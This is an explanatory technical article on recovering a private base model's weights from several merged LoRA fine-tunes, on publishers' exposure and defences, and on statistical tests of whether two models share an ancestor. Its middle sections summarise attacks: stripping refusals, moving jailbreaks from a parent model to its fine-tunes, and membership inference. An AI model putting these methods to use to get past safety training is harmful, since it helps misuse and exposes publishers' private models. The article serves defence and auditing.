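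The failure at rank 32 probably comes from the search rather than a lack of information. Three independent updates of rank 32 determine the base if the matrix has at least 96 rows and 96 columns, and the ViT's matrices have 768 of each. Unless the updates overlapped heavily, five fine-tunes should have been more than enough. The search has to work out which of 160 directions belong to which model, and it may have got stuck or run out of time, since the researchers allowed at most 300 rounds for the ViT. An investigator can run it for longer, start it from a different guess or use a better algorithm, so a publisher cannot rely on this failure for protection.

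Rank alone does not predict when the method will fail. The method recovered the base weights very accurately from five Stable Diffusion fine-tunes of rank 32 and from eight Mistral fine-tunes of rank 64. The size of the matrix, the number of fine-tunes and the similarity of their updates probably all matter, but no published test varies them one at a time.

Horwitz and colleagues also tried six Stable Diffusion fine-tunes from CivitAI with different ranks: one of rank 8, three of rank 32, one of rank 64 and one of rank 100. The recovered model had a W-Error of −14.5, compared with −7.0 for the average, and an LPIPS of 0.073, compared with 0.307. They call this a minor decrease in performance from the main Stable Diffusion test. The typical error per weight was nearly 50 times higher than in that test and the LPIPS eight times higher, but the images were still much closer to the original model's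 than the average's were.

The number of fine-tunes needed also depends on what counts as success. Mistral with DPO had the lowest W-Error of the four tasks, but its text matched the base model's only once the researchers used eight fine-tunes. Its fine-tuned weights are so close to the weights being recovered that W-Error is −9.9 even before any recovery. A W-Error that would be impressive for the ViT can therefore mean that little of Mistral's fine-tuning update has been removed.

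### What the Mistral tests measure

The 15 supervised Mistral models are less varied than a publisher's range of models would be. Each was trained on a random 80% of the same dataset, so any two share, on average, four fifths of their training examples. Their training settings differ only in the random seed.

This overlap shows up in the weights. Averaging 12 unrelated updates should reduce the squared error about twelvefold, but here it fell only about fourfold, roughly as expected if 17% of each update's squared size were common to all 12 models. Spectral DeTuning still removed nearly all of this shared part, since similarity alone does not prevent recovery. Similar updates may make the search harder, though, which could partly explain why this task needed the most fine-tunes and left the largest share of the update behind. A publisher that sells separate models for coding, medicine and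 customer service would probably produce less similar updates. Its models might also differ in rank or training settings, which the Mistral tests do not cover.

The DPO results are hard to reconcile with the training Horwitz and colleagues describe. They write that each DPO model continued the training of the supervised model with the same seed, so the DPO models should carry both sets of changes and lie at least about as far from Mistral-7B as the supervised models do. Their measured distance is only a quarter as large. The common component of the changes has almost vanished too, since averaging eight DPO models reduced the squared error about sevenfold, close to the eightfold reduction expected for unrelated updates.

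The benchmark's data suggest an explanation. Hugging Face lists the original Mistral-7B as the target for both tasks, and the example code there adds each DPO adapter directly to the original model's weights. If the DPO adapters contain only the changes from preference training, the resulting test models skip the supervised stage, and no one would release such models as finished products.

The ranks support the same conclusion. Two separate adapters of rank 64 can add up to a combined update of rank 128, but the recovery allowed only rank 64 and still came extremely close to the target. The other possibility is that DPO kept training the supervised adapter, which would have kept the rank at 64. But then DPO would have had to undo most of the supervised changes, which is unlikely at a quarter of the learning rate. Neither the paper nor the documentation of the code and data settles the question.

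The DPO test shows that the method can remove eight small rank-64 updates from a 7-billion-parameter model very precisely. It is weaker evidence about a model that has gone through both stages of training, whose update would be larger and possibly have twice the rank. For a publisher with such models, the supervised result of −16.5 is the more cautious guide, though it also comes from rank-64 updates.

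### Rounding to 16 bits

All of these results depend on merged weights stored at high precision. The dataset on Hugging Face has the base weights and adapters as 32-bit numbers, and the merging code also works in 32 bits. The main recovery script downloads this dataset, according to the project's instructions as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The published experiments therefore don't cover merged files rounded to 16 bits.

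People do merge models at that lower precision. A typical script, from a working note on the document-sharing site HackMD, loads the base in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and then merges the adapter into it.

Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, the numbers it can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can move a weight by up to 0.00006 and typically moves it by about 0.000035. The supervised Mistral update typically changes a weight by about 0.000046. So for weights of this size, the rounding error is about as large as the update the method is supposed to find.

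Rounding also breaks the low-rank pattern because it acts on each weight separately. The difference between a rounded fine-tune and its base is therefore no longer confined to 64 directions, and the sharp gap in the singular values that the investigator uses to estimate the rank may blur or disappear.

Rounding merged weights to bfloat16 often restores the base model's original values. Suppose a base weight is 164/8192, or about 0.02002, which bfloat16 can store exactly, and fine-tuning adds 0.00004. The next number bfloat16 can store is 165/8192, or about 0.02014. The sum, 0.02006, is closer to the old value, so the merged file contains the original base weight.

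If the updates follow a normal distribution, the supervised update would leave about four fifths of the base weights near 0.02 unchanged, and the DPO update is so small that it would leave practically all of them unchanged. An investigator could estimate the base weights without matrix decomposition by taking the most common value at each position across several releases. This would fail at positions where most of the fine-tunes moved the weight in the same direction.

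Bfloat16 represents smaller weights more finely. Near 0.002, the available numbers are about 0.000015 apart and the typical rounding error is about 0.000004, a tenth of the supervised update. Most of the changes therefore survive rounding, and the investigator would still need something like Spectral DeTuning to remove them. The result is unlikely to match the benchmark's errors of 10⁻⁸, because the rounding error in the input is already hundreds of times larger.

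An investigator may not need that much accuracy. If the base was originally in bfloat16, its weights can take only certain values, and rounding each recovered weight to the nearest one removes any error smaller than half the gap between adjacent values. For weights near 0.02, half the gap is about 10,000 times the typical error that remained after the supervised recovery. How well the whole procedure would work on 16-bit releases is an open question, but a fairly simple experiment could answer it by rounding the benchmark's merged models to bfloat16 and running the recovery again.

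### Full fine-tuning

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues left recovery from fully fine-tuned models to future research and called it probably the hardest case. They did not test other parameter-efficient methods either. There still appears to be no published method that recovers an unknown base from full fine-tunes.

Spectral DeTuning depends on a limit on the rank of each fine-tune's weight changes. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so a method for full fine-tunes would need another way to separate the base weights from the changes.

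Even if most of a full update lies in a few strong directions, removing them might improve recovery only modestly. Suppose that 64 directions account for 90% of the update's squared size, and that an investigator with eight fine-tunes removes exactly those directions from each. If the remaining 10% were unrelated across the models, averaging all eight would reduce the typical error to about a ninth of the size of the original update. Averaging without removing any directions would already reduce it to about a third, so the removal would improve accuracy by a factor of about three, compared with factors of thousands or more in the LoRA tests.

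Most later research on reversing the effects of fine-tuning has had a different aim. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), for example, presents a way to restore abilities that a model lost during fine-tuning. The method subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned ones, keeps only the directions of change whose singular values exceed a calculated threshold, and adds those back to the base. It requires the base weights as input, so it can't be used to recover them.

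Ecosyste.ms recorded in July 2026 that the original code repository had last changed in April 2025. The repository's instructions still listed the scripts for preparing one's own collection of fine-tunes as "coming soon", so anyone who wants to test a new set of releases has to write those scripts themselves.

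## Judging whether a set of releases exposes its base model

A publisher that keeps its base model private needs to know whether others can recover the base from its released models. Horwitz and colleagues considered such recovery a serious danger. Their method recovers the whole base without using training data or running a model. The publisher cannot undo the exposure, because people keep copies of published files. In 2024 the researchers knew of no defence and warned that the same weakness in future superhuman models could be catastrophic.

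Publishers were releasing foundation models in several versions, as Meta did with Llama 2 and its Code Llama variants, and LoRA was becoming a normal part of training strong models. The researchers knew of nobody who had yet combined the two by releasing several LoRA fine-tunes of one model, but they worried that someone would and wanted to warn publishers first.

### What has to be true for a base to leak

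A base model leaks by this route only if it is unreleased and its publisher has released several fine-tunes of it as merged weights, each with a low-rank update. The recovered model will lack refusals only if the safety training was part of those separate updates, because any change that all the releases share remains in the recovered model.

The published tests do not meet the first condition, because all three base models in the benchmark are public. The tests are good evidence that the method works, but they do not show that anyone has used it to recover a publisher's private base model.

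### Model families and fine-tuning services in 2026

As of December 2026, no public family of foundation models appears to meet all the conditions. Publishers do not always say how they fine-tuned a model, so such a family could exist unnoticed. Anyone with the models' weights could check by measuring the rank of the differences between them.

Fine-tuning services are likely to produce such a family because they make many fine-tunes from one starting model. But when customers can download the weights, the starting model is usually open. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) contrasts Together AI, which fine-tunes open models and lets customers download the adapter, with OpenAI, whose customers can use their fine-tuned models only through its API. Thinking Machines' Tinker service uses LoRA, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company's own model on Tinker, Inkling,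 is also public, with its full weights on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

Amazon comes closer to the dangerous arrangement. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes a service that gives customers early checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of Amazon's proprietary Nova models to train further on their own data. But customers host the resulting models on AWS, and Info-Tech Research Group notes that the documentation describes no way to export the weights. If Amazon allowed exports and the customisation used low-rank updates, a few customers who started from the same checkpoint could pool their files and recover that checkpoint.

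Mistral AI's *Forge* lets customers deploy custom models in an environment of their choice. Training can also run entirely in the customer's own data centres, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. A customer who trains in-house normally must already have the starting weights, so it has nothing to recover. Recovery would matter if Mistral did the training itself, started from an unreleased base and delivered merged LoRA models to several customers.

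### If the base is already public

Recovering a base model exposes nothing new if that model is already public, but the publisher must check that its fine-tunes started from the public model itself. Suppose a hospital group trains all the weights of a public base model further on patient records and keeps the result private. It then publishes five merged LoRA fine-tunes of that private model. Recovery returns the private model rather than the public base, because the private model is the last common ancestor of the five releases.

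### One aligned model with many LoRAs on top

When every release comes from one aligned model, recovery can reach only that model, not the original base. If that model is already public, as Inkling is, recovering it exposes nothing new.

The publisher may instead sell the aligned model only through an API while releasing specialised versions as merged files. Recovery would then give competitors the private aligned model. The publisher would lose commercially, and the recovered weights could also help people attack other products made from the same model.

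The risk from recovery depends on what training the releases share. If a publisher trains a common model to follow instructions and then adds refusals separately to each product, recovery yields a model that follows instructions but lacks those refusals. That model could be more useful than the raw base to someone planning misuse, so the safety training belongs in the shared stage.

Later releases can also undo the protection. If the publisher then releases three merged LoRA fine-tunes made directly from the original base, those three may expose that base, whatever the earlier models had in common.

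### Several separately aligned LoRA versions of a private base

This plan exposes the base model. Horwitz and colleagues tested the same arrangement with Mistral. Their main tests used eight and twelve fine-tunes, but three can be enough in principle, so a publisher should treat the base as public once three such models are out. Staying below eight is not a safe limit, because the released files will still be available when someone finds a better algorithm, and the researchers expected later methods to need fewer fine-tunes.

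Even one release can contain most of the base model's weights unchanged. In the Mistral tests, LoRA changed only the attention matrices, which hold about 1.3 billion of the model's 7.2 billion weights. Each merged model therefore kept more than four fifths of the base weights, and only the rest had to be recovered.

Exposure also builds up over time. A publisher might release versions in January, March and June, judging each harmless on its own. The June release can expose the base model behind all three, and withdrawing the January version by then would achieve little.

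### One full fine-tune

No published method recovers a base from a single full fine-tune. A single merged LoRA fine-tune is not enough either, as long as its adapter stays private.

A full fine-tune does not protect other releases, however. If the publisher also releases several merged LoRA fine-tunes of the same base, an investigator can ignore the full fine-tune and work from the LoRA fine-tunes.

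### Regaining behaviour without the weights

Even when a publisher keeps its base weights private, others can train the released model to behave more like its base. OpenAI released the aligned model gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 without its base, and within two weeks Jack Morris had published a modified version called gpt-oss-20b-base. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025) reports that he trained a small LoRA update on ordinary web text, to make the model continue text as a base model would, and merged it into the released weights. The update had about 60 million parameters (0.3% of the model's total), and training took four days on eight data-centre graphics cards.

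The modified model complied with requests that the original refused. It also reproduced three of the six book excerpts Morris tried. But some of the alignment remained, and the model sometimes still behaved like a polite assistant when prompted like a chatbot. Morris said he had recovered, with some error, the base model's "distribution", meaning its pattern of outputs.

His method updated only three layers and left the rest at the values OpenAI had released, so it could not have restored all the original weights if OpenAI's post-training had changed more than a small part of the network. Outsiders also cannot measure how close the behaviour came to the true base model's, because they don't have that model for comparison.

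People can also weaken the safety training of open models more directly. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small amount of further training compromised aligned models, and *SLDR* (2026) reviews a family of methods for repairing a model's safety after fine-tuning. Hiding the base therefore does little to stop someone who only wants a model that won't refuse, because they can modify the aligned release or start from a public base of similar ability.

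### What the exact weights add

Unlike retraining, exact recovery leaves no assistant habits behind and adds no new errors. It matters most when the base model is better than any public alternative, because a competitor could then build its own products on the recovered weights without paying for pre-training.

Recovering the base also exposes the updates, since subtracting it from each release leaves what fine-tuning changed. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* found that the LoRA updates it examined differed mainly because of their training objective. An investigator could therefore learn something about how a publisher trained each release.

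Access to the base model also makes the fine-tuning data easier to investigate. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested fifteen membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Five of them use the pre-trained model as a reference, and the paper found that access to that model increased the leakage. Under cautious fine-tuning settings, the attacks reached a score of 0.775 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This risk exists from the start if the base is public, and arises for a private base once someone recovers its weights.

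Access to a parent model can also help people attack fine-tunes whose weights they have never seen. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They fine-tuned each of eight released chat models on five tasks, producing 40 targets. The simulated attacker had the parent's weights but could not query the target. A jailbreak counted as successful if it drew a harmful answer from both the parent and the target.

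On 100 harmful requests, the new attack's success rate, averaged over each parent's five fine-tunes, ranged from 62.6% to 89.0% across parents. An established attack adapted to the same conditions succeeded 9.4% to 39.6% of the time. In a separate test on LoRA fine-tunes, the new attack succeeded 66% to 85% of the time.

The parents in this study were already aligned, although Tan and colleagues call them "pretrained". The results therefore apply most directly to a publisher that has trained many LoRAs on a private aligned model. Someone who recovered that model from a few merged releases could use it to prepare attacks on sibling models that the publisher offers only through an API. It is less clear whether a raw base model would be as useful to an attacker.

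Having the exact parent helped but was not essential. Prompts made on an unrelated model were usually less effective, yet many combinations of models still had success rates above 60%. An attacker may also get good results from a released sibling without recovering the parent. The extra risk to a publisher is therefore how much better the attack works with the exact parent than with these alternatives, which is a smaller difference than the headline figures suggest.

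Recovery also has a defensive use. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) mentions a method for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. The method works less well without the base model's weights. An auditor with several merged LoRA fine-tunes could in principle recover those weights and then apply the method.

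### Defences

In the table, "argued" means that the defence follows from the mathematics or from what the method requires, but no published experiment appears to have tested it against base-weight recovery.

| Measure | Status | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights on the publisher's servers | Argued | Denies the investigator the files |
| Align once, then make every release from the aligned model | Argued | Hides the original base but not the aligned model |
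| Use full-rank updates for every release | Argued | Removes the low-rank limit that recovery depends on |
| Release at most two merged LoRA variants | Argued | Leaves more than one possible base |
| Release at lower precision | Untested | Uncertain, and may even help the investigator |
| Reorder the hidden units differently in each release | Untested | Probably only a delay |
| Keep part of each adapter in secure hardware | Tested on one image model | Resisted recovery while the keys stayed secret |

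For open releases, a shared alignment stage is the best of these. It takes little extra effort if the publisher plans for it before the first release, and releasing more models does not weaken it as long as they all start from the aligned model. The shared stage should be a full fine-tune, because a low-rank one could later help an investigator recover the original base.

Full fine-tuning of every release takes more compute than LoRA. Raising the LoRA rank is no substitute, because the search at rank 32 probably stalled and a better one could succeed. Adding a little random noise to every merged weight would also make the updates full-rank, with less compute than full fine-tuning. Recovery could then no longer be exact, but averaging across releases would remove some of the noise, leaving only about a third of it with nine releases. The recovered model would probably behave much like the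 base, so noise too weak to harm the released models is unlikely to hide the base model's capabilities.

Limiting the number of variants protects the base only while the publisher controls how many are released. A publisher that stops at two merged models could still have its base recovered if a customer or business partner released a third. Horwitz and colleagues suggested changing the training so that recovery would need an impractically large number of fine-tunes. No published method appears to do this yet.

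Rounding to lower precision can return many merged weights to exactly the values they had in the base, so publishers should test whether it hides the base before relying on it. It is a tempting defense because they often round their weights anyway.

Reordering a release's hidden units would stop the base weights from cancelling when an investigator subtracts that release from another. Tan and colleagues used a secret reordering and a rescaling of the attention weights to defend against their own jailbreak attack. In tests on four model families, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. Base-weight recovery is harder to prevent this way because the investigator has the weight files. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the investigator could match each hidden unit to its closest counterpart in another release and restore a common order. Random rescaling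 would be harder to undo, but the researchers acknowledge that an attacker with the protected weights might work out an approximate key.

Researchers appear to have tested only one defence against Spectral DeTuning, and it is for models that run on phones and similar devices. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes the four strongest singular directions from each protected base matrix and puts them into the adapters. It then splits off the strongest part of each adapter as a key, which stays in secure hardware. With the key, the device can reproduce the intended model exactly, using less than 1% more computation.

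In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the recovery error stayed high however many adapters the attacker collected. This is probably because every file the attacker can read lacks nearly the same part of the base, so comparing the files does not reveal it.

The protection depends on keeping the keys secret. Combining a key with the stored files produces W + BA, the ordinary merged weights, so someone who extracted the keys for several adapters could run the usual recovery. Ahn and colleagues exclude leaked keys from their threat model. The method also doesn't suit an open release, where everyone needs to be able to run the model.

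It protects the base model's behaviour less well. Removing the four directions lowered the score for how well images matched their captions from 0.267 to 0.118, but retraining the model on 100,000 examples raised it to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

Other recent defences address retraining instead of base-weight recovery. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tests whether LoRA can get around a lock meant to make a small language model expensive to fine-tune. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) includes tests of whether a protected image generator can relearn Van Gogh's style. A publisher may want this protection too, but resistance to retraining doesn't show that a set of releases hides its base model.

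### A check before release

A publisher can work through these steps before each release, including releases that seem minor.

1. Assume that someone will regain base-like behaviour from the released weights. If that would be unacceptable, keep the weights private, whatever the release plan.
2. Find the exact checkpoint from which the planned release and its relatives separate. If that checkpoint is already public, recovery has nothing to add and the check can stop here.
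3. Decide what the loss of that checkpoint would mean. Look at whether it contains the safety training, whether it learned from confidential data and whether the company offers other products made from it. If its publication would be acceptable, the release can go ahead.
4. List every descendant of the checkpoint that anyone outside the company has or will receive. Include customers' copies, withdrawn models and adapter files. If a merged model and its exact adapter are both on the list, treat the adapted matrices as exposed.
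5. Count the merged LoRA fine-tunes on the list, including the planned one. If there are three or more, treat the checkpoint as exposed. If there are one or two, record that the next such release may expose it.
6. Measure the ranks of the differences between the files, at the precision in which they will go out. Low-rank differences confirm that the releases have the structure that recovery needs, even if the training records suggest otherwise.
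7. Run the recovery on the whole set and compare the result with the true checkpoint, layer by layer. Only the publisher can do this while the checkpoint is private. Success proves that the set exposes it, but failure does not prove that the set is safe.
8. If the set exposes a checkpoint that must stay private, hold back the new release and rebuild it from an aligned model that can safely become public. If the files already released are enough for recovery on their own, plan on the basis that others may have the checkpoint.

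## Testing whether two models share an ancestor

An auditor often has the weights of two models but no reliable record of where either came from. A low-rank difference between the weights reveals merged LoRA fine-tunes of one base, but most full fine-tunes leave no such pattern. A general lineage test has to measure how similar two models are, then judge whether independent models could be that similar. Two models are independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they later trained on the same data.

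### Distance and cosine similarity

The simplest measures treat each model as one long list of numbers. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists. Cosine similarity compares their directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for identical lists and usually close to 0 for long, unrelated lists. *AttnDiff* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which lines up corresponding layers of two models, joins each model's weights into one list and takes the cosine of the two lists.

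This works well when nobody has disguised the models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 language models with a pool of 49 candidates. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 for related pairs and 0.03 for unrelated pairs.

Both measures fail when the hidden units are reordered. The small network from the earlier reordering example has the stored weights 1, 0, 0, 2, 3, 5. Swapping its two hidden units changes the list to 0, 2, 1, 0, 5, 3. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 30, and each list has a squared length of 39, so the cosine is 30/39, or about 0.77, even though both versions compute the same function. In a layer with thousands of hidden units, a random reordering leaves hardly any weight lined up with its counterpart.

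Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, measured how shuffling hidden units affects fine-tunes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Shuffling lowered each fine-tune's cosine similarity with its base by at least 0.93, to at most 0.07. Two pairs of independent models scored 0.09 and 0.16, so by this measure the shuffled fine-tunes looked less related to their bases than the independent models did to each other.

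Neither measure has a natural cut-off. A distance of 50 might be small for one architecture and large for another, and long fine-tuning can move a model far from its parent, so an auditor needs to know what scores independent models would get.

### Reordered copies as the reference

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to generate those reference scores from the two models themselves. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. The paper treats only the initial weights as random and every other choice, including the training data and its order, as part of a fixed training procedure. Two models with separately drawn initial weights therefore satisfy the null hypothesis even if they learned from the same documents or one learned from the other's outputs.

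The test has four steps:

1. Compute a similarity score for the two models, such as the distance between their weights with the sign reversed.
2. Make T copies of the first model, each with its hidden units in a new random order.
3. Compute the same score between each copy and the second model.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the original, add 1, and divide by T + 1.

The result is a p-value, the probability that the score would rank at least this high if the models were independent. If some copies tie with the original, the test breaks the ties at random.

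Suppose an auditor makes 99 copies. The original scores 0.93 against the suspect model, and every copy scores below 0.02. No copy reaches the original's score, so the p-value is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. If the original had scored 0.004 and 36 copies had scored at least as high, the p-value would be 37/100 = 0.37, which is no evidence of a relationship. With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, however similar the models are, and a p-value of one in a million would require at least 999,999 copies.

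The p-value is exact because the order of the first model's hidden units is random. The same initial weights were equally likely to have been drawn with the units in any other order, and training would have preserved that order. The developer was therefore as likely to have produced any of the reordered copies as the original. If the second model is independent, the original is equally likely to take any rank when it and the copies are sorted by similarity to the second model. With 99 copies, an independent pair has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of getting a p-value of 0.01. This holds for any similarity score, although a poor one makes the test miss more related models.

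The argument requires two things of the first model. The developer must have drawn its initial weights in a way that treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. Training must also treat them alike:

π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰))

Here θ⁰ is the initial weights, A is the training procedure and π is a reordering. Under this condition, reordering after training gives the same model as reordering before it. Common training algorithms such as Adam meet the condition because they apply one rule to every unit. A procedure that set each unit's learning rate by its position in the file would break it. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, also breaks the condition as written, but Zhu and colleagues prove a version for randomised training that covers dropout.

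The proof assumes only that the second model is independent of the first. Developers who know how they trained their own model can therefore test someone else's without trusting its publisher's claims. However, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so the test can still miss a related model. If someone shuffled the second model's hidden units after fine-tuning, the first model's original order no longer fits it better than any other order, and the p-value will look like that of an independent pair.

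### A faster version that matches rows

Making enough copies to get a very small p-value would take too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues devised a second test that needs no copies. It uses the structure of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. A Transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which has thousands of hidden units. One of the MLP's matrices, the up-projection, has a row for each hidden unit.

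The test computes the cosine between every row of this matrix in one model and every row in the other. It then finds the one-to-one matching of rows with the highest total similarity. In related models, row 1 tends to match row 1, row 2 to match row 2, and so on. In independent models, every possible matching is equally likely. With five rows there are 120 possible matchings, so all five rows would match their counterparts by chance once in 120 times. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 rows in each block, which makes even partial agreement by chance very unlikely.

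Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the matching comes to the original order:

r = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₕ²) / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of rows and dᵢ is the distance between row i and the position of its match. The correlation r is 1 if every row matches its counterpart and averages 0 for random matchings. Since the distribution of r for random matchings doesn't depend on the models, a standard formula converts r into a p-value. The formula is a close approximation when there are thousands of rows.

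Each block gives a p-value, and Fisher's method combines them by adding up their logarithms. The method requires the p-values to be independent, and they are, because reordering the hidden units in one block doesn't affect the others. Combining them makes the test much more sensitive. If each of 32 blocks gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 0.00000002.

### Results on 210 pairs of Llama models

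Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. The models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are independent. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. The distance test gave each related pair a p-value of 0.01, the minimum possible with the 99 reordered copies it used. Row matching gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent at full precision.

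For the independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts. In the comparison of Llama-2-7B with Amber, an independent model of the same shape, about three quarters of the reordered copies resembled Amber more than the real Llama did. With an even spread, a cut-off of 0.01 should flag one or two of 141 independent pairs by chance, so a p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence when an auditor has tested many pairs.

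The traces survived extensive further training in one of the related models, the mathematics model Llemma. Zhu and colleagues report that it was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. (Tang and colleagues give 700 billion.) Row matching still gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent. Fine-tuning on that scale changes the weights a great deal, but evidently most hidden units still resemble their original versions more than any other unit.

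The p-value was also below the limit for Llama-2-70B and Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI. Two other models of the same shape, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 when compared with Llama-2-70B. Miqu therefore shares ancestry with Llama 2, though the test cannot show which came first.

A check for false alarms used two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same dataset with the same settings, differing only in their initial weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, the p-values from the distance and row-matching tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, giving no evidence that the models were related. Training stopped at 18 billion tokens, under 1% of what was used for Llama 2. In theory, longer training can't raise the false alarm rate of these tests, but a test without such a proof would need a longer trial.

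### Matching activations in altered models

An auditor who suspects a disguise needs a test that ignores the order of the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues built one from the gated MLP, a design that many current language models use:

MLP(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The gate matrix G and the up-projection U each have one row per hidden unit. σ is a simple nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and D carries the result back to the rest of the model. Because each unit's gate output multiplies its up-projection output, reordering the rows of G requires reordering the rows of U in the same way. The researchers conjecture that this holds in general but have not proved it.

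The test runs both models on the same text and records the gate and up-projection outputs for each hidden unit. It matches the units of the two models using the gate outputs, matches them again using only the up-projection outputs, and computes the rank correlation between the two matchings. If one model descends from the other and its hidden units were shuffled, unit 1 might match unit 7,204 by gate outputs, and it should then match unit 7,204 by up-projection outputs too. If the models are independent, the two matchings should agree only by chance.

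The evidence that the result is a true p-value is empirical, not a proof. Across the 141 independent Llama pairs, the values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and for all 69 related pairs they fell below the computer's numerical limit. In the check with two models trained on the same data, this test gave values from 0.81 down to 0.03. The lowest came at the last of the four points, which could be chance but is a reason to repeat the check on fully trained models.

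Zhu and colleagues also took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced one of its MLPs with a new one that had twice as many hidden units and was trained to reproduce the old one's outputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 blocks. When they compared the replaced block with the original Llama 2, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for every block except block 31, where the new MLP imitated the old one poorly and the p-value was still about 10⁻²⁶.

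The replacements started from fresh random weights, so a low value for a single block can result from either close imitation or inherited weights. The difference matters little to an auditor here, because training such a replacement requires the original block.

For models without gated MLPs, the researchers first train a gated MLP to imitate each model's existing MLP, then compare the two imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ this way, while GPT-2 and its predecessor, which OpenAI trained separately, scored 0.36.

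### Tracing the blocks of a pruned model

Activation matching can also compare any block of one model with any block of another, even when the models differ in size. Meta had reported making Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which means removing parts of the model and training what was left. Zhu and colleagues compared all 32 blocks of the larger model with all 28 blocks of the smaller one and counted any p-value below 0.0001 as a match. If the models were unrelated, the chance of finding at least one match in these 896 comparisons would be about 1 in 11.

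Each block of the smaller model matched exactly one block of the larger, in the same order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, which suggests that Meta removed blocks at regular intervals. The pruning also cut the hidden units per block from 14,336 to 8,192. In the first block, the surviving units were spread across the original list rather than taken from one end.

The traces were fainter in Llama 3.2-1B, a smaller model also pruned from Llama 3.1-8B, with matches for 13 of its 16 blocks. A missing match therefore does not prove that a block is new.

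Models can also share some parts and not others, which a single score for the whole model would not show. Zhu and colleagues applied row matching to individual matrices of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model that took some layers from Mistral-7B. In the first block, the attention query matrix had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while the gate and up-projection matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72.

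### Multiplying a block's matrices together

Thakur and Khoury remove the effect of reordering by algebra, so their test has no need to run the models or match hidden units. They use the fact that each part of a Transformer block adds its result to its input, which makes it a residual block. In the simplest case, a matrix W_in carries the input to the hidden units and a matrix W_out carries the hidden values back. The test multiplies the two:

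M = W_out W_in

If P reorders the hidden units, W_in becomes PW_in and W_out becomes W_outPᵀ. The new product is

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out (PᵀP) W_in = W_out W_in

because PᵀP is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The small network from earlier shows the cancellation in numbers. Its second matrix times its first is (3, 10), and the product is still (3, 10) after the hidden units swap places. Rescaling cancels too: if one hidden unit's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, M stays the same.

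M cannot serve as a fingerprint as it stands, because training gives it a similar feature in every residual network. A large share of M lies along the identity matrix, usually with a negative sign, even in models with no common ancestor. A test based only on the strength of this feature ranked a related pair above an unrelated one just 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

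R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here d is the number of rows in M, I is the identity matrix, and the trace tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries. If M has rows (−3, 1) and (2, −5), its trace is −8 and its average diagonal entry is −4. Subtracting −4 from each diagonal entry leaves R with rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). In a test on small GPT-2-style models, this step reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

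The method computes R for every block and takes the cosine between the R of each block in one model and the R of each block in the other, giving less weight to blocks where the common feature is weak. It then finds the best one-to-one pairing of blocks and averages the cosines of the pairs. The score is 1 for identical models and near 0 for independent ones.

On those small models (about 30 million parameters), descendants made by fine-tuning, merging a LoRA update, pruning or quantization all scored at least 0.855. No independent model or distilled student (a model trained from scratch to imitate another's outputs) scored above 0.004.

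The test on public models compared Llama-2-7B with three known descendants and seven independent models of the same shape:

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.995 |
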